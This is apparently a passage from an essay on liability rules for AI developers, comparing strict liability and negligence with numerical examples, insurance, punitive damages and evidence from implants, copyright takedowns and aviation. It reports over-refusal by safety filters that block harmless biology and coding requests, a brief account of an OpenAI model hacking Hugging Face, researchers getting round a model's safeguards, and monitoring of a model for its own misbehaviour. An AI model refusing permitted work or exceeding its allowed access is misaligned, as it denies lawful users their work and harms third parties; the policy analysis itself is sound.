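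Under strict liability, the developer pays for all the harm but keeps only a small part of the benefit, so it withholds a model that would have left society 84 better off. Under negligence, it pays only if it was careless. The safeguard costs 4 and prevents 18 of harm, so leaving it out would be negligent under Hand's test, and the developer would owe at least 18.

Negligence gives the best result here partly because of the numbers chosen. If the developer kept 17 instead of 15, it would release the model with the safeguard under strict liability too. It would also have to compensate the victims of the remaining 12 of harm, whom a careful developer doesn't have to pay under negligence.

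### When courts misjudge care

Many victims of a careless developer will never sue, and others will fail to prove their case, but negligence liability can still give the developer enough reason to add a safeguard. The safeguard here costs 4 and prevents 18 of harm, so a developer that expects to pay for more than about 22% of that harm (4/18) will still add it.

Errors against careful developers can do more damage. Suppose the developer expects juries to wrongly blame it for half of the remaining harm of 12. It would then earn 15 − 4 − 6 = 5 from releasing the model with the safeguard. It could instead install a much stricter filter that no jury would criticise. This filter also costs 4 to run and cuts the harm to 10, but it refuses so many lawful requests that the model is worth only 80 to society and 12 to the developer.

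The developer earns 12 − 4 = 8 with the stricter filter, so it chooses that one. Society gains 80 − 4 − 10 = 66, which is less than the 70 it would gain with no liability. The developer will make this choice whenever it expects to pay for more than a quarter of the remaining harm. Judges can reduce this danger by dismissing weak claims early, which Ramakrishnan thinks they should perhaps do often. The kind of certification Ball proposes would also make verdicts easier to predict.

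### When nobody can observe care

Some precautions leave little evidence. A jury may be unable to tell whether a safety team searched for new jailbreaks thoroughly or superficially. Suppose a thorough search costs 1 and cuts the remaining harm from 12 to 8. Under a negligence rule, the developer skips the search because no victim could prove the omission.

Under strict liability, the developer saves 4 in damages by spending 1. It also now earns 15 − 4 − 1 − 8 = 2 by releasing the model, so it no longer withholds the model. Society gains 100 − 5 − 8 = 87, compared with 84 under negligence. Strict liability is therefore most attractive where good care costs little but is hard for outsiders to see, which fairly describes much safety work inside AI companies.

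### The case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, is the best-known advocate of strict liability for advanced AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares developing advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Courts already apply strict liability to both activities because they remain seriously risky no matter how careful people are. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, published by Tech Policy Press, makes the same argument using nuclear waste as the comparison.

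The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of technology, proposed strict liability for general-purpose AI during the debate on the EU's since-abandoned AI Liability Directive. Fernandez (2023), in *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence*, argued that victims cannot get the evidence to prove fault. Strict liability would also spare judges from setting a standard of care for systems whose answers even machine-learning experts often cannot explain.

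Fernandez also relied on a standard economic argument about how often people do risky things. A lorry driver who takes a longer route for the scenery puts more pedestrians at risk, but no court would call the detour careless if he drove well. If he had to pay for every accident, he would take the longer route only when it was worth the extra risk. Similarly, a developer under strict liability has to consider whether to release a risky model at all, as well as how carefully to release it.

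Weil has argued that negligence law cannot deal with dangers nobody knows how to prevent, because a victim could not name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing something too dangerous can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), for example, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. This reply is sound for a model that should never have gone on sale, but it doesn't help with the unseen precautions described above.

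The tiger comparison also fits malfunctions better than misuse, because a tiger can injure someone without a third party's involvement. American courts have generally refused to apply strict liability to people who sell dangerous things, as opposed to those who use them. The Restatement gives guns as an example, because the danger lies in improper use and not in the sale. It also excludes activities in common use, and powerful models will fit that description better each year. Strict liability for misuse would probably require legislation.

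### Benefits that the developer does not keep

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability, reflected in the −1 in the first table, is that it makes a developer bear all of an activity's costs even though other people enjoy many of its benefits. He thinks these externalised benefits are unusually large for general-purpose models, as they are for computers and the internet.

In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) replies that developers and their customers capture most of the benefits of more capable AI, while outsiders bear most of the risk. In the example, the developer falls short by only 1, and its customers may gain much of the other 85. They should therefore be willing to pay slightly more, and the developer would then release the model. This argument works for a bank that saves millions by using a model, but less well for free services, open weights and benefits to people who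 aren't customers.

In an older and harsher version of the reply, an English judge said in *Powell v. Fall* (1880) that if the profits from a dangerous machine cannot cover the damage it does, its owner should stop using it. Ramakrishnan answers that real markets sometimes lose products that society badly needs. He gives the example of vaccines, where the threat of lawsuits probably reduced supply until Congress protected the manufacturers.

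Another answer to the objection, favored by both the economist Steven Shavell and Weil, is to keep strict liability and subsidize activities that help outsiders. A subsidy of 2 would be enough to make the developer in the example release its model, but the model might still not answer useful questions. Suppose a hospital's security officer asks for code to test a flaw. The answer is worth $50 to the hospital and earns the developer 10 cents. Some people who ask the same question are criminals, so each answer also causes an expected $1 of harm.

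Society gains $49 from the answer, but under strict liability the developer loses 90 cents by giving it. A general grant doesn't change that, because the developer receives the money whether or not the model answers. Only a subsidy for each useful answer would help, but officials would have to set it for an enormous range of questions, which Ramakrishnan considers unworkable. This is the most persuasive argument against a general rule of strict liability for misuse, because over-refusal happens one request at a time.

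Lawmakers could limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the line. A model that attacks a power grid unaided may be abnormally dangerous, but a model that finds flaws in software, whether complicated or simple, is much harder to classify. He adds that once many such models exist, releasing another may help defenders more than attackers. The difficulty seems smaller for pathogens than for hacking, because far fewer people have a lawful need for the dangerous ability. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, likewise argue that different AI harms call for different rules.

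### Harm larger than the developer's assets

A company cannot lose more than it owns, so any liability rule has less effect when the harm is very large. Suppose the expected harm of 30 comes from a 3% chance of a disaster costing 1,000, the safeguard cuts that chance to 1.2%, and the developer has assets of only 200.

Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay 6 (3% of 200) without the safeguard and 2.4 (1.2% of 200) with it. The safeguard costs 4 but saves only 3.6, so the developer releases the model without it. In the first example, by contrast, strict liability kept the model off the market.

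Negligence works better here. A developer that adds the safeguard owes nothing if disaster strikes and earns 11. One that leaves it out is liable, because the safeguard would probably have prevented the disaster, so it expects to pay 6 and earns only 9. Ramakrishnan makes the same argument about developers facing trillion-dollar harms. He adds that under negligence a company's lawyers can tell its leaders that good safety practices may save the company from bankruptcy, but they can't make that argument under strict liability. However, a developer with assets below about 133 would skip the safeguard under either rule.

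#### Insurance

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil accepts that ordinary damages cannot deal with the largest harms. The paper combines strict liability with compulsory insurance, and the required cover would rise with a model's dangerous abilities. The developer would then pay for the risk in advance through premiums, even if it could never pay for a disaster.

Suppose the law required the developer in the example to insure against the full 1,000, and the insurer charged exactly the expected cost of claims. Under strict liability, the premium would be 30 without the safeguard and 12 with it. The developer would again have a reason to add the safeguard, but its return would again be −1, so it would withhold the model. Under negligence, the premium would be high for a careless developer and close to zero for a careful one, so the developer would add the safeguard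 and release the model. Compulsory insurance therefore solves the problem of limited assets but not that of externalised benefits.

This depends on insurers being able to tell good safeguards from bad ones. If they charge every developer the same premium, being careful doesn't lower a developer's premium. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that insurance usually tempts policyholders to take less care when it covers harm to others than when it covers harm to themselves, because people who might be hurt have another reason to be careful. It also stresses that insurers can influence developers only as far as the law makes developers liable. Immunity from liability for misuse would remove most of the reason to insure against it.

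Insurers may also refuse to cover developers' liability for misuse. They prefer many small, unrelated losses, like house fires in different towns, but thousands of criminals could use the same new jailbreak in one week.

#### Punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil observes that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. To make developers pay for risks that nobody will insure, he would have courts add punitive damages to ordinary compensation in earlier cases, where they can still award damages.

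Suppose a model creates a one in 1,000 chance each year that someone will use it to cause a $2 trillion disaster, for an expected cost of $2 billion a year. Suppose also that smaller attacks of the same kind happen about once every five years and leave victims who can sue. If a court added $10 billion to the damages each time, the developer would pay an average of $2 billion a year for the risk of the disaster.

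To do this arithmetic, a jury would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. Existing law also reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so a careful developer would not owe them unless a legislature changed the rule. Even then, the award might be unconstitutional, because the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. A developer that could not afford the $10 billion would also have the same weak incentives as before.

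### Evidence from other industries

Critics often warn that liability will keep useful products off the market. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who contends that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and put smaller AI developers at a disadvantage. Researchers have tested similar claims in other industries, with mixed results.

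#### Medical implants

The closest parallel to a general-purpose model may be the plastic used in medical implants. In the 1980s, large chemical companies such as DuPont sold polymers to many industries, including implant makers. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the material and still had money. Makers of silicone faced similar suits over breast implants, and many suppliers stopped selling to implant makers of any kind.

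Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured the effect of liability risk on new inventions by comparing American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants because those products had failed for separate reasons. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. American firms also did worse than foreign ones, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. That difference makes falling demand for implants a less likely explanation.

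The suppliers' own patenting did not fall noticeably, even at DuPont, because implants were a tiny part of their business. Congress responded in 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects suppliers that take no part in designing or making the implant, much as the component-supplier rule does. Implant patenting began to recover gradually four or five years later. Galasso and Luo estimated that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but did not subtract the value of any injuries avoided.

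They expect the same thing could happen in AI, where large suppliers sell to many small firms that would go bankrupt if sued. A developer might, for example, stop serving medical start-ups while continuing to sell to advertisers. The parallel is imperfect because DuPont could not make its polymer safe in some implants and not in others, whereas a developer that hosts its model can add safeguards for a risky use. Leaving the coding and security markets would also cost AI developers far more than leaving the implant market cost DuPont. The study is therefore better evidence about liability for what deployers do than about liability for a developer's own carelessness.

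Other studies suggest that liability can encourage innovation. According to Galasso and Luo, Viscusi and Moore found in 1993 that large American firms with higher liability insurance costs also spent more on research. In earlier work, Galasso and Luo found that medical device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' malpractice liability, probably because doctors then had less use for devices that prevent injuries. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, their 2026 paper, reports that lawsuits over medical devices reduced launches of new products of the same kind, but not patenting, and seemed to lead firms to develop safer devices. Liability can therefore affect which products firms invent, as well as how many.

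#### Copyright notices

The copyright safe harbour for websites offers a better parallel to over-refusal. A site that promptly removes material after a complaint is protected from liability, while one that wrongly removes a lawful page usually loses very little. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield examined a random sample drawn from more than 108 million removal requests sent to Google's search engine. They doubted the validity of nearly 30% of the sampled requests. In about 4%, the page the sender wanted removed did not match the copyrighted work.

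These figures count removal requests, not removals, so they do not measure how much lawful material disappeared, but they do show how many mistakes a system can produce when errors in one direction carry almost no penalty. An AI developer is in a similar position when it refuses a request, because the user rarely has any remedy. However, a user who meets too many refusals can switch to another model, which gives developers a much stronger commercial reason to be accurate than a search engine has when it drops a single page.

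#### Small aircraft

American makers of small aircraft shipped 17,811 planes in 1978 and only 928 in 1994. They blamed much of the collapse on lawsuits. In 1994 the General Aviation Revitalization Act ended most claims against them over aircraft more than 18 years old. By 2000 shipments had risen to 2,816. Cessna, which had stopped making small piston-engined aircraft in 1986, started again. A growing economy also helped, and the industry never came close to its old size, so liability can explain only part of the decline.

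Surprisingly, Helland and Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) found that accidents became about 14% less likely for aircraft whose makers the law now protected from liability. Owners flew a little less, retired old aircraft and took more precautions. This finding applies poorly to the misuse of AI. Pilots who could no longer expect compensation had a strong reason to protect themselves, but a criminal has no such reason, and a hospital patient can do almost nothing to protect herself from the misuse of a model she has never used.

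### What safeguards cost now

The drawbacks of AI safeguards are easier to measure than their benefits, and the launch of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 produced unusually detailed figures. The model came with filters that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy its abilities into a rival model. Flagged requests go to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is told. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that this happened in less than 5% of sessions and that the filters sometimes caught harmless requests.

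*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a somewhat higher rate from outside testing, where the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis recorded a switch to the weaker model on about 8% of its test tasks. The two percentages measure different things, since a session can contain many requests and a set of hard test questions is not typical use. The paper also notes that businesses using the API received a refusal instead of a switch unless they turned on switching themselves.

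Some users are also affected far more than an average shows. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked, so a novelist might never notice the filters while a biologist could hardly use the model for work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced in August that an update had cut biology-related switches by about 85%. Doctors and students benefited most. The company said the model remained unusable for professional biology research or drug development because it still blocked subjects such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic planned to give vetted researchers wider access.

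The launch did not necessarily leave these users worse off. An independent LessWrong review, also titled *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argues that the realistic alternative to using the weaker model 5% of the time was using it all the time. Anthropic similarly says that waiting for better filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months. This argument is a fair defence of a temporary restriction, but it becomes less convincing the longer the restriction lasts.

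Newer models have not removed the trade-off. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 had fewer false alarms than Fable 5 at launch, but still more interruptions than the less capable Opus 5. It also reports that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than the previous version, but refused more harmless ones too.

Safeguards also use computing power. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the company monitors all of the model's work with outside tools, "with significant compute cost", but gives no percentage. That system looks for misbehaviour by the model itself, though monitoring users takes computing power in much the same way. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that filters aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons added 23.7% to the cost of running a model and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. The company's *Constitutional Classifiers++*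 (2026) describes a version that needed about one fortieth of the computing power of a simpler design and refused only 0.05% of ordinary requests.

Filtering for a narrow danger now has few drawbacks, but filtering for cyberattacks still has larger ones, mostly because attackers and defenders ask such similar questions. Developers pay for the computing power and lose some customers, but most of the harm from wrong refusals falls on lawful users. Business customers also give up some privacy. For example, Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days so it can look for attacks spread over many requests.

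### Whether developers would add safeguards anyway

Anthropic accepted these costs before any court had held a developer liable for misuse by a stranger. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. The developer in the first table would have had no reason to do this without liability, so that example omits other reasons a developer might have for strengthening safeguards.

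It leaves out, among other things, pressure from governments. Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government imposed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round its safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone until 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The company says weaker models could find the same software flaws. If so, the filter hindered lawful programmers while adding very little safety. Over-refusal can evidently result from political pressure as well as fear of lawsuits.

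Embarrassment can also lead developers to strengthen safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that after one of OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, the company paused training new models for two weeks to strengthen its internal safeguards and delayed its Astra model by several weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes added protections against misuse and an initial limit on who could use the most advanced hacking abilities. Neither company's behaviour proves that liability is unnecessary, because both already faced lawsuits and could expect more.

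Ramakrishnan also cites research suggesting that companies fear the bad publicity from a lawsuit more than the damages. Negligence suits produce more bad publicity than strict liability suits would, because victims have to find out what the company knew and which precautions it rejected.

Ramakrishnan and two co-authors argued in Lawfare that regulation would do more than tort law to control the most advanced models, and that tort law should fill the gaps. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagreed, arguing that liability makes developers pay directly for the risks they create. The events of 2026 favour the first view for the most alarming abilities, because officials acted on them within days without any victim having to sue.

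Ordinary fraud or an attack on a single hospital rarely attracts a government's attention, and not every developer has a reputation for safety to protect. In those cases, the prospect of paying damages may be a developer's main reason to spend money on a safeguard that protects strangers.
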